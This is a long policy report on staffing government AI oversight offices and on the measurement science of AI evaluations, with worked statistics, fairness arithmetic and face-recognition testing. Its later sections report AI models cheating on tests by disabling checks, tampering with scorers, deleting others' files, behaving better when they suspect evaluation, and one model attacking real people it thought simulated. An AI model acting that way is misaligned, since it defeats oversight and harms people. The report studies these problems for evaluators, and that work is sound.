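*Higher pay* is the obvious method, but governments can't come close to matching AI companies' salaries. According to The New York Times, most staff at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The advertised salary for the director was £100,000 to £162,500. Some recruits called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that the institute competes by offering a sense of purpose and interesting work, and that it should expect people to leave. These salaries also cause resentment when a new specialist earns more than the senior official who supervises her.

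*Special hiring powers* speed up recruitment. British law normally requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, which takes months. The candidates the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Commission, which enforces the rule, piloted "Class Approvals". These let the institute fill certain types of role without open competition if it held technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly. After the pilot, the Commission allowed more such appointments and offered the same approach to other organisations.

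One drawback is that these appointments are initially short. Stuart (2024), then head of the Civil Service Commission, reminded departments that it initially approves such exceptions for up to two years. For example, the Commission approved the institute's Head of Testing for 24 months (Civil Service Commission, 2025). A specialist might spend the first six months learning how government works and the last six looking for another job. The other drawback is unfairness, since people outside the institute's networks may never hear of the vacancy. Publishing the senior appointments afterwards lets outsiders spot favouritism but doesn't give them a chance to apply.

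In the United States, new recruits face a different risk, because federal employees are easier to dismiss in their first year or two. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) described reports that the Trump administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, mainly recent hires. The AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old, so a large share of its staff were recent hires. The centre also requires US citizenship, which rules out much of the field. The British institute, by contrast, had an American leading the team that attacks models' safeguards.

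*Secondments* bring in people who remain employees of a university, company or charity. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits alongside ordinary federal jobs. A secondment is quick and may cost the government little, but the official's loyalties may be divided, because she goes back to her old employer, which may have paid her salary throughout. This problem extends beyond industry. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder closely linked to effective altruism. Critics objected that this gave concerns about existential risk an unfair advantage.

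*Industry fees* give an office income that doesn't depend entirely on annual budgets. New York intends to use them for DIGIT. But companies may gain a say in how the office spends the money, as drug companies did in the United States. Contributions in kind raise a similar problem, because a government that relies on free use of a company's products has a reason to avoid quarrels with that company. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will work on detecting biological threats.

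*Contractors* can start quickly and supply skills that an agency needs only occasionally. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including tests for biological and cyber risks. But a contractor may also want work from the developers it assesses. Contractors are also better used to supplement an agency's own specialists than to replace them, because the agency needs enough expertise to write the contract, choose a good contractor and notice poor work.

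### Capture and the movement of staff

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, which rarely requires bribery. Officials may go easy on a company that could hire them later, or they may have absorbed the industry's view of what is reasonable while working in it.

People move between AI laboratories and government. The British institute's chief technology officer once led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister and told The New York Times that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework", became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. By the time the Carnegie report on California's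 law appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had gone to OpenAI.

A count of such moves doesn't show that anyone behaved differently, and research from other fields is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined law firms defending the kind of cases they had brought had on the whole been tougher, apparently because toughness showed their skill. It also found some signs of leniency among those who went to firms in Washington. The results may differ because patent examiners go on to work for the firms whose applications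 they granted, while law firms want to hire lawyers their clients would be afraid to face in court.

On that reasoning, AI evaluators look more like patent examiners. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator who wants to keep working with them knows whom she might offend. Waiting periods before officials can join a developer would help, as would rules that keep them from assessing a former or likely future employer. But these restrictions make recruitment harder, because a researcher who can't return to her field for two years may well refuse the job.

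Defenders of hiring from industry usually answer worries about capture by saying that a regulator without such recruits depends on what companies tell it. This argument is strong for frontier models, because much of the knowledge of how to train and test them exists only inside the companies. An official who has run such tests knows how a poor set-up can make a model look weaker than it is, and can ask about it. The argument is much weaker for the hiring tool, because a labour economist or statistician from a university can calculate selection rates and question a vendor's validation study without having worked for a software company.

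Financial ties are easier to deal with than habits of thought. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. Governments can also be too quick to reject people with ties to industry. Burns lasted four days at the American centre, and Khanna says many people believe the administration's hostility to Anthropic was the reason. If so, the centre lost a well-qualified leader because of politics rather than any identified conflict of interest.

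Dependence on developers for access to their models may be a more serious source of capture than staff's career ties to industry. The British institute can test a new model early only if the developer agrees, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer even if none of its staff ever worked in industry. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and there is no clear evidence that it has softened a finding. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't fully check whether it has. A legal right to test models would remove this pressure, which would persist even if the institute were banned from hiring from the laboratories.

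### Evidence that competent officials change outcomes

No study has yet measured whether expert staff make AI regulation work better. The best indirect evidence comes from government purchasing, where researchers can observe prices and delays across thousands of offices.

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) used records of 16 million public purchases in Russia to examine why some offices paid more than others for nearly identical items. Many officials bought for several organisations, and many organisations used several officials, so the researchers could separate the effect of the person from that of the organisation. Together the two accounted for 39% of the variation in price. Buyers who paid less did not get worse results and tended to do better on other measures of quality.

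They also examined a rule that favoured domestic suppliers in bidding. It improved results substantially, but only where the officials in charge were ineffective. This finding may matter more for AI than the 39%, because it shows that a policy's effects can depend on who carries it out. An office with weak staff might do better with a simple rule, such as a fixed list of tests and a deadline, and one with strong staff might do better with discretion to investigate what looks suspicious.

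*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis et al., 2020) linked US federal contracts for services and construction to employees' answers about their own offices in a government-wide survey. Good staff may choose offices with easy contracts, which would bias a simple comparison. The study therefore used deaths among certain kinds of employees, because these change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. It found that more competent offices had fewer delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. It estimated that if every office had been as competent as those at NASA, contracts in the sample would have finished 4.8 million days sooner in total and overruns would have been $6.7 billion lower. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the effect.

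Both studies are good evidence that officials' ability matters even when the law and the task stay the same, but they apply only partly to AI. When a purchasing officer buys printer paper or a bridge repair, the price and completion date are on record. A government evaluator who misses a dangerous capability in an AI model may never learn of the mistake, so she and her managers cannot improve by comparing results. The finding on cooperation is still a reason for concern about small offices that replace their leaders every few months.

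Since 1992 drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees to review their applications, and in return the FDA has aimed to meet deadlines negotiated with them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from about 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to about 3.5% in the eight years after, but there were so few withdrawals that the difference could easily be due to chance.

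The amount of funding seems to have mattered more than its source. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the number of review staff explained faster approvals better than the use of company fees to pay them. Congress could presumably have achieved much of the same speedup with tax revenue. The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals clustered in the two months before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those months were several times more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the estimates were imprecise.

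The lesson for an AI office is to collect fees without promising quick decisions in exchange. But the comparison is imperfect, because drug companies have more reason to pay. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it, so it benefits when reviewers work faster. A developer doesn't need the British institute's permission to release a model, so it would gain much less by paying for more testers. Fees would better suit a body like DIGIT, which can require companies to pay, or a future licensing scheme.

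The federal staff cuts of 2025 might seem to offer a test of what happens when a government loses technical staff. In February, 21 employees of the former US Digital Service, a White House team that repaired government technology, resigned in protest at the work they were asked to do. On 1 March the administration closed 18F, a group of about 90 people who helped agencies build and buy software. The same month, the Washington Post reported that the Social Security Administration's website had crashed four times in ten days while the agency was cutting staff.

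This is weak evidence about expertise, because the agency was changing its procedures and dealing with a rush of worried callers at the same time. A convincing study would compare similar agencies that lost different numbers of technical staff, as Decarolis and colleagues did using staff deaths. The cuts are better evidence of how easily an incoming administration can undo years of recruitment. That applies to AI offices, where a few departures can remove most of what the government knows about a subject. If only one person in an office knows how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the office can't do that work after she leaves, whatever its budget and legal powers.

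## Measurement science: what a sound test of an AI system requires

Measurement science is the work of making test results sound, and even an expert official can't do much with an unsound result. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the American testing centre at NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman say that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that the science of AI evaluation is so immature that policymakers should also draw on history and simulations.

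In a sound test of an AI system, the evaluators choose a property, design tasks to measure it, score the results, estimate the uncertainty, and record enough for someone else to reproduce the work. Care at a later step can't make up for a mistake at an earlier one. For example, a larger sample can make the result more precise, but it can't correct for having chosen the wrong property.

### Kinds of test

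A *benchmark* is easy to repeat and useful for comparisons, because every system is given the same tasks. The hiring tool's benchmark might consist of old applications from people whose later performance the employer knows, and the frontier model's might be a set of practice break-ins.

One successful attack in a *red-team exercise* proves that a weakness exists. But the exercise is less suited to comparisons, because the attackers change their approach as they learn, and the number of successes depends on their skill and how long they work.

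A *capability evaluation* tests what a system can do. Evaluators may use a benchmark or let the model work through a long task with software tools. A *propensity evaluation* examines what a system tends to do. A regulator would want to know both, because a model may be able to break into a network but refuse nearly every request to try.

A *field study* examines a system in actual use. An employer could follow its new staff for a year to see whether those with high scores did the job better. Keller and colleagues say that evaluators often neglect field studies. Such studies are also hard because the employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. One remedy is to interview, and sometimes hire, a random sample of applicants with low scores.

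Human uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves people's performance compared with the status quo, usually through a randomised trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that these studies increasingly inform decisions about safety and model release. An evaluator might give half of a group of novices a frontier model and the other half only internet search, then compare how far each half gets into a practice network. The evaluator should assign the novices at random, because those who would choose the model may already be better hackers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

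### Choosing the property

Construct validity is hard to achieve because evaluators can't observe an abstract property such as intelligence or safety directly. They have to measure a proxy, and they can draw unsupported conclusions if they forget that it is a proxy. Keller and colleagues give the example of measuring accuracy on maths problems and then making claims about mathematical reasoning.

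The vendor of the hiring tool can't observe who will be a good employee, so it might build and test the software using managers' ratings of past staff. If managers gave women lower ratings for the same work, the software could predict the ratings accurately and still misjudge the women. An evaluator might want to know whether the frontier model can attack a well-run company network, but test it on small puzzles that each contain one planted flaw. A high score might then show only that the model can solve such puzzles.

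Psychologists, who have long measured things like personality, developed several checks for this problem. The tasks should cover every important part of the property (content validity), and the scores should predict later performance (predictive validity). Scores should also agree with scores from other tests of the same property (convergent validity), but not too closely with scores from tests of different properties (discriminant validity). If scores on a reasoning test almost exactly track scores on a general knowledge test, the reasoning test may mostly measure knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

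*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well their creators handled such questions. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them down by keyword and then with a language model. A team of 29 specialists read the rest. Nearly every paper they kept had at least one weakness. Although 78.2% defined the property being measured, nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators intended.

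These percentages are approximate. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when the team reviewed 46 of them twice, agreement was moderate (0.52 out of 1, adjusted for chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not describe the tests that developers rely on most.

### Turning the property into tasks

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks that the evaluators could have set, and a sample chosen for convenience can mislead. Bean and colleagues mention a maths exam for students without calculators, which uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's good score on it doesn't show that the model can handle larger numbers. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on readily available data, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

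Some tasks also demand skills that the evaluators did not mean to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, such as one that programs use to exchange data. A model might get the answer right but lose the mark for formatting it incorrectly. Evaluators can check for this by separately testing whether the model can use the format.

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions, or something very close to them. The model may then recall answers that it could not have worked out. This probably happened with GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, since models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind. A benchmark can lose its value in this way without anyone cheating, because test questions spread across the web into training data and developers keep whichever methods raise their scores on popular benchmarks.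 The vendor of the hiring tool can make a similar mistake by testing the tool on the same applicants whose records it used to build the tool.

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that would grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't judge the quality of secret questions, so they have to trust whoever wrote them.

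*Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to bring out a system's full ability. Suppose the frontier model fails to break into the practice network. It may lack the ability, but the evaluators may also have worded the instructions badly, given it no tools for scanning the network, or stopped it after ten minutes. Its safeguards may have made it refuse, in which case an attacker who removed them could still use the ability. So a failed test is weak evidence of inability, though the evidence is stronger if the evaluators tried hard to elicit the ability.

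Success is much stronger evidence than failure, provided that the model did not cheat. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, lists some ways of cheating in *Best Practice* (2026). Models have searched for the answers online, found solution files left in the test environment, and disabled checks they were failing. Evaluators can read the logs and cut off internet access when the task doesn't require it.

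The network advises evaluators to experiment with prompts and reasoning effort, which is roughly how long a model works on a problem before it answers. They should do this on different tasks from the ones that produce the final score, because otherwise they will fit the settings to the quirks of those tasks and overstate the model's ability. The network calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. An evaluator with 200 tasks would then have only 40 to 60 for the final result and may well need to write more.

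### Scoring the results

Scoring is easy when each task has one short right answer. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some tasks, meaning the answer had to be identical to the stored one. This works for "42" but not for an explanation, which can be worded in many ways. Some evaluators therefore have a language model grade the answers, a method used in 17.1% of the benchmarks. The grader can make mistakes, so the network wants evaluators to compare its grades with human ones on a representative sample. The network also warns that a decision to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily.

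Evaluators must also decide how to combine repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it has a 64% chance of getting in at least once. An evaluator could truthfully report either 5% or 64%. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can easily keep trying.

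The same arithmetic also applies to a system that people depend on every day, where occasional errors add up. If the hiring tool reads an application correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of reading 20 in a row without a mistake.

### Estimating the uncertainty

*A model passes 120 of 200 tasks.* Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, so that the average is 0.6. If the chance of passing a task is p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another, is the square root of that:

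√(0.24 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

For a sample of this size, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 6.8 points, on either side of the average, so it runs from about 53% to 67%. If evaluators repeated the procedure many times with new tasks, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

This interval is wide enough that, if a regulator required extra precautions for any model with a true pass rate above 65%, the test would not show whether this model needed them. With only 50 tasks, the interval would run from about 46% to 74%. Halving an interval's width requires four times as many tasks.

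Comparisons between models are even less certain. Suppose a second model passes 130 of a different set of 200 tasks, or 65%. The standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, so the second model's lead is 5 points, give or take 9.5, and the first model may be better. Evaluators can usually narrow this range by giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task. But only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

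The right interval also depends on which kind of accuracy the test is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced a publication on evaluation statistics in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its performance on a much larger set of similar questions. The simple formula gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy, but its interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A regulator usually cares about generalised accuracy, because attackers and job applicants will give a system inputs that are not in the benchmark.

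NIST also tried a more elaborate statistical model on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy, but these depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check. The statistical model also estimated how hard each question was. On one set of science questions, difficulty for the language models had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels, so evaluators who use human judgement to pick hard tasks may choose ones that are easy for AI.

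Suppose that testers send the frontier model 300 harmful requests and its safeguards block every one. The observed failure rate is zero, so the formula above gives a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − q)^300. When q is 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So even if one request in 100 got through, testers would see no failures about one time in 20.

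The 95% upper limit is the failure rate q at which (1 − q)^300 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close approximation. The test can't rule out a failure rate that would produce nearly 10,000 harmful answers in a million such requests. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Even these limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn much less from 300 rewordings of one request than from 300 different requests. Attackers also look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random, and a skilled red teamer might find in an afternoon a method that none of the 300 requests used.

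### Reproducing the result

A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives much the same result. A reliable test can still be invalid, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is consistent but wrong. The average score can hide a lack of reliability. In NIST's data, a set of models scored roughly 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether arguments were logically valid. But the same model was more likely to get a logic question right on one attempt and wrong on the next than it was with a table question.

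A second team may fail to reproduce a result for ordinary technical reasons. Different companies can run nominally the same model in ways that significantly change its abilities, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save money. The output can also vary even when evaluators turn off deliberate randomness, because of how the provider groups requests. The network therefore wants evaluators to keep complete logs and record the model version, provider, settings and exact test code. Anyone who tests the hiring tool needs similar records, since the vendor may update the software between recruitment rounds.

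Even with good records, test results can mislead. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so two teams could reproduce the same misleading result. A company that runs its own tests may also report only the flattering results, so it matters who runs the tests.

### What NIST recommends

NIST has started to turn this knowledge into voluntary guidance. The main document is a draft on automated benchmarks for language models, which NIST announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March. The international network based its advice for outside evaluators largely on the draft.

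The ethics camp expressed some support in its comments. A group of civil rights and civil society organisations praised NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Princeton University researchers used their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) to point the agency to their work on the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

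Benchmarks are one kind of test, and the guidance on other kinds is newer. In November 2026 NIST released a draft on human uplift studies, described in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. NIST has also tried mixing methods. In a pilot of an evaluation programme called ARIA, it combined different types of data in one assessment, but it was still working out how to carry the uncertainty through to the final figures.

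The hiring tool may not use a language model, in which case much of this guidance would not apply to it. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a better fit because it also covers older statistical systems. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment, starting from the organisation's own objectives. That is sensible for an employer that wants to know whether the software works, but a vendor could choose objectives that its product is sure to meet.

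### Fairness, and a choice that measurement cannot make

Even evaluators who have accurately measured the hiring tool's errors for two groups of applicants may be unable to say whether it is fair, because common definitions of fairness can conflict. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a mathematical identity that shows why they conflict. She was studying software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, but the identity applies to any tool that sorts people into two classes.

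Call an applicant "suited" if he or she would do the job well. For each group, define four quantities:

- p is the base rate, the share of applicants in the group who are suited.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of those the software passes who are suited.
- FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of suited applicants whom the software rejects.
- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of unsuited applicants whom the software passes.

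In a group of N applicants, pN are suited, and the software passes p(1 − FNR)N of them. These people make up a share PPV of everyone who passes, and the unsuited make up the remaining 1 − PPV. So for each suited person who passes, (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuited people pass too. Multiplying gives the number of unsuited people who pass, and dividing that by the total number of unsuited people, (1 − p)N, gives the false-positive rate. N cancels out, leaving Chouldechova's identity:

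FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The only exception is a tool that never passes an unsuited applicant. Suppose that PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 for both groups, and that the base rates are 50% and 30%. With 200 applicants in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
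|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants | 100 | 60 |
| Suited applicants who pass | 70 | 42 |
| Unsuited applicants | 100 | 140 |
| Unsuited applicants who pass | 30 | 18 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

The vendor could call the tool fair, correctly pointing out that a pass means the same thing in both groups and that suited applicants have the same chance of passing. A critic could reply, also correctly, that an unsuited applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to pass as one from group B.

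The vendor could try to satisfy the critic by making both error rates 30% in each group. In group B the software would then pass 42 suited and 42 unsuited applicants, so its PPV would fall to 50%, compared with 70% in group A. A recruiter who noticed this might distrust passes in group B, including those of suited applicants.

A more accurate tool would reduce the conflict but not remove it. If PPV rose to 0.9 in both groups and FNR stayed at 0.3, the false-positive rates would still differ, at about 8% and 3%. The base rates are also worth checking. If "suited" means "rated highly by past managers", and those managers underrated group B, the true base rates may be closer than the recorded ones.

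But if the base rates do differ and the tool makes mistakes, someone has to decide which rates should be equal. The answer may depend on the consequences of a mistake. In hiring, a false positive gives someone an undeserved chance, while in criminal justice it may keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. A statistician can work out how many people each rule would affect, but can't determine which rule is right.

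## Whether AI tests can support regulatory decisions

Officials would need test results to enforce a law that required extra safeguards for any frontier model that can break into a well-defended company network, and barred employers from using hiring software that rejects too many suitable applicants. Even a precise score from a test with good construct validity might be a poor basis for their decisions. The score also has to predict how the system behaves in use (predictive validity), and the company should not be able to raise it without improving the system. The test also has to stay informative as systems improve, since laws often stay in force for decades and some AI tests have stopped being informative within a year.

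### Face recognition: a public test with a long record

NIST has compared face recognition software for more than 20 years. Any developer can submit an algorithm free of charge. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developer never sees, and publishes the results under the developer's name. There is no pass mark, and developers can submit new versions later.

Face recognition software can compare a face with a single stored photograph (one-to-one matching), as at a passport gate, or search a whole database (one-to-many matching), as when police look for a suspect. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to recognise someone. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the user sets the threshold for a match. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

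In December 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published NIST's study of demographic differences, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Women had more false positives than men, and children and elderly people also had high rates. False negatives varied less between groups, often by a factor of less than three.

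Some algorithms developed in China had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter, though the study did not establish the cause. In one-to-many searches, where a false positive can make an innocent person a suspect, African American women had the highest false-positive rates. But a few of the search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so buyers did not have to accept large gaps in order to use the technology.

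The error rate of the best facial recognition search algorithms in NIST's tests fell from 4.1% in 2014 to 0.08% by April 2020, according to *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems* (Crumpler, 2020). In 2022 the Security Industry Association, a trade body, calculated from NIST's data that the accuracy of the 20 best algorithms ranged only from 99.7% to 99.8% across Black and white men and women. Such figures can hide large gaps, since false positive rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 both correspond to accuracy above 99.8%. The US National Academies concluded in 2024 that demographic differences had shrunk but persisted even in the most accurate algorithms.

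Facial recognition improved partly for reasons other than NIST's tests. The best algorithm's error rate had already fallen to about 0.2% by 2018, a year before the demographic study, and NIST attributed the gains mainly to deep neural networks. Developers also had larger collections of photographs, customers who wanted fewer mistakes, and critics who had publicly embarrassed several large companies. The tests probably helped by giving buyers a fair comparison and developers a target, but nobody knows how much, because there is no similar industry without public tests to compare this one with.

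### Predicting behaviour in use

NIST's photographs are often better than the ones users have. Crumpler cites a leading algorithm whose error rate rose from 0.1% on good police photographs to 9.3% on pictures of people who might be in shadow or looking away.

A system's error rates can also depend on the user's settings. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of software that police use to search custody photographs. At one of the lower thresholds, the software returned false positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported that police leaders had earlier raised the threshold to reduce this bias, then reversed the decision when forces complained of fewer leads. A regulator who approved the software at the higher threshold would have learned little about its effects at the lower one.

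Car crash ratings are an example of test results with good evidence of predictive validity. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American body, crashes new cars and rates them from "good" to "poor". Two of its researchers, Teoh and Lund (2011), compared its side-impact ratings with a decade of road deaths. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjustment for age, sex, and the type and weight of the vehicle. The study shows that the ratings predict deaths, but not how many lives the institute saved by publishing them.

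Such evidence is scarce for frontier models, partly because the worst outcomes are rare and the models change every few months, so regulators have to judge how closely a test resembles real use. One of the more realistic tests is Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks) that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described in December 2026. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a route into a company network where nobody has planted one.

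The security firm SpecterOps helped build the test network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above about 78%.

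Other networks may be harder to hack than the one AISI used. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. On the other hand, a real attacker may have human helpers and can choose the weakest of thousands of companies. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning, so a law that used the word would have to define it.

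Predicting what a model tends to do is harder still. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test covers 25 scenarios and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

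The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be chance, but it may not carry over to other work. Gray Swan's figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured an average of about 10% for the same model on a different benchmark, and 34% on a single task that tempted it to cheat. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about high-stakes settings. That is plausible, but a regulator would need evidence from those settings before relying on it.

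### When a model suspects a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and fully switch on their pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognise tests, but an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. A model's ability to recognise tests is called *evaluation awareness*. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

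If a model considers that it might be in a test, there are two possible explanations for its good behaviour there. It may behave well generally, or it may do so only when it suspects that someone is checking. Only the first would justify confidence in how it will treat real users. The model's suspicion doesn't by itself prove that it behaved differently.

It therefore matters how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic has published little about the size or even the direction of this effect in Mythos 5.2. Some early evidence comes from a related model, Fable 5.2. When peralice told it that a task was part of a benchmark on behaviour, its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. The work covers only one task, and peralice calls it very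 tentative. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), Anthropic and AISI have disagreed about whether newer models behaved better in one set of tests because of improved training or because they suspected a test.

Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test, apparently believing that they were simulated. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for this belief. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as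 important evidence even if the model thinks the situation is simulated.

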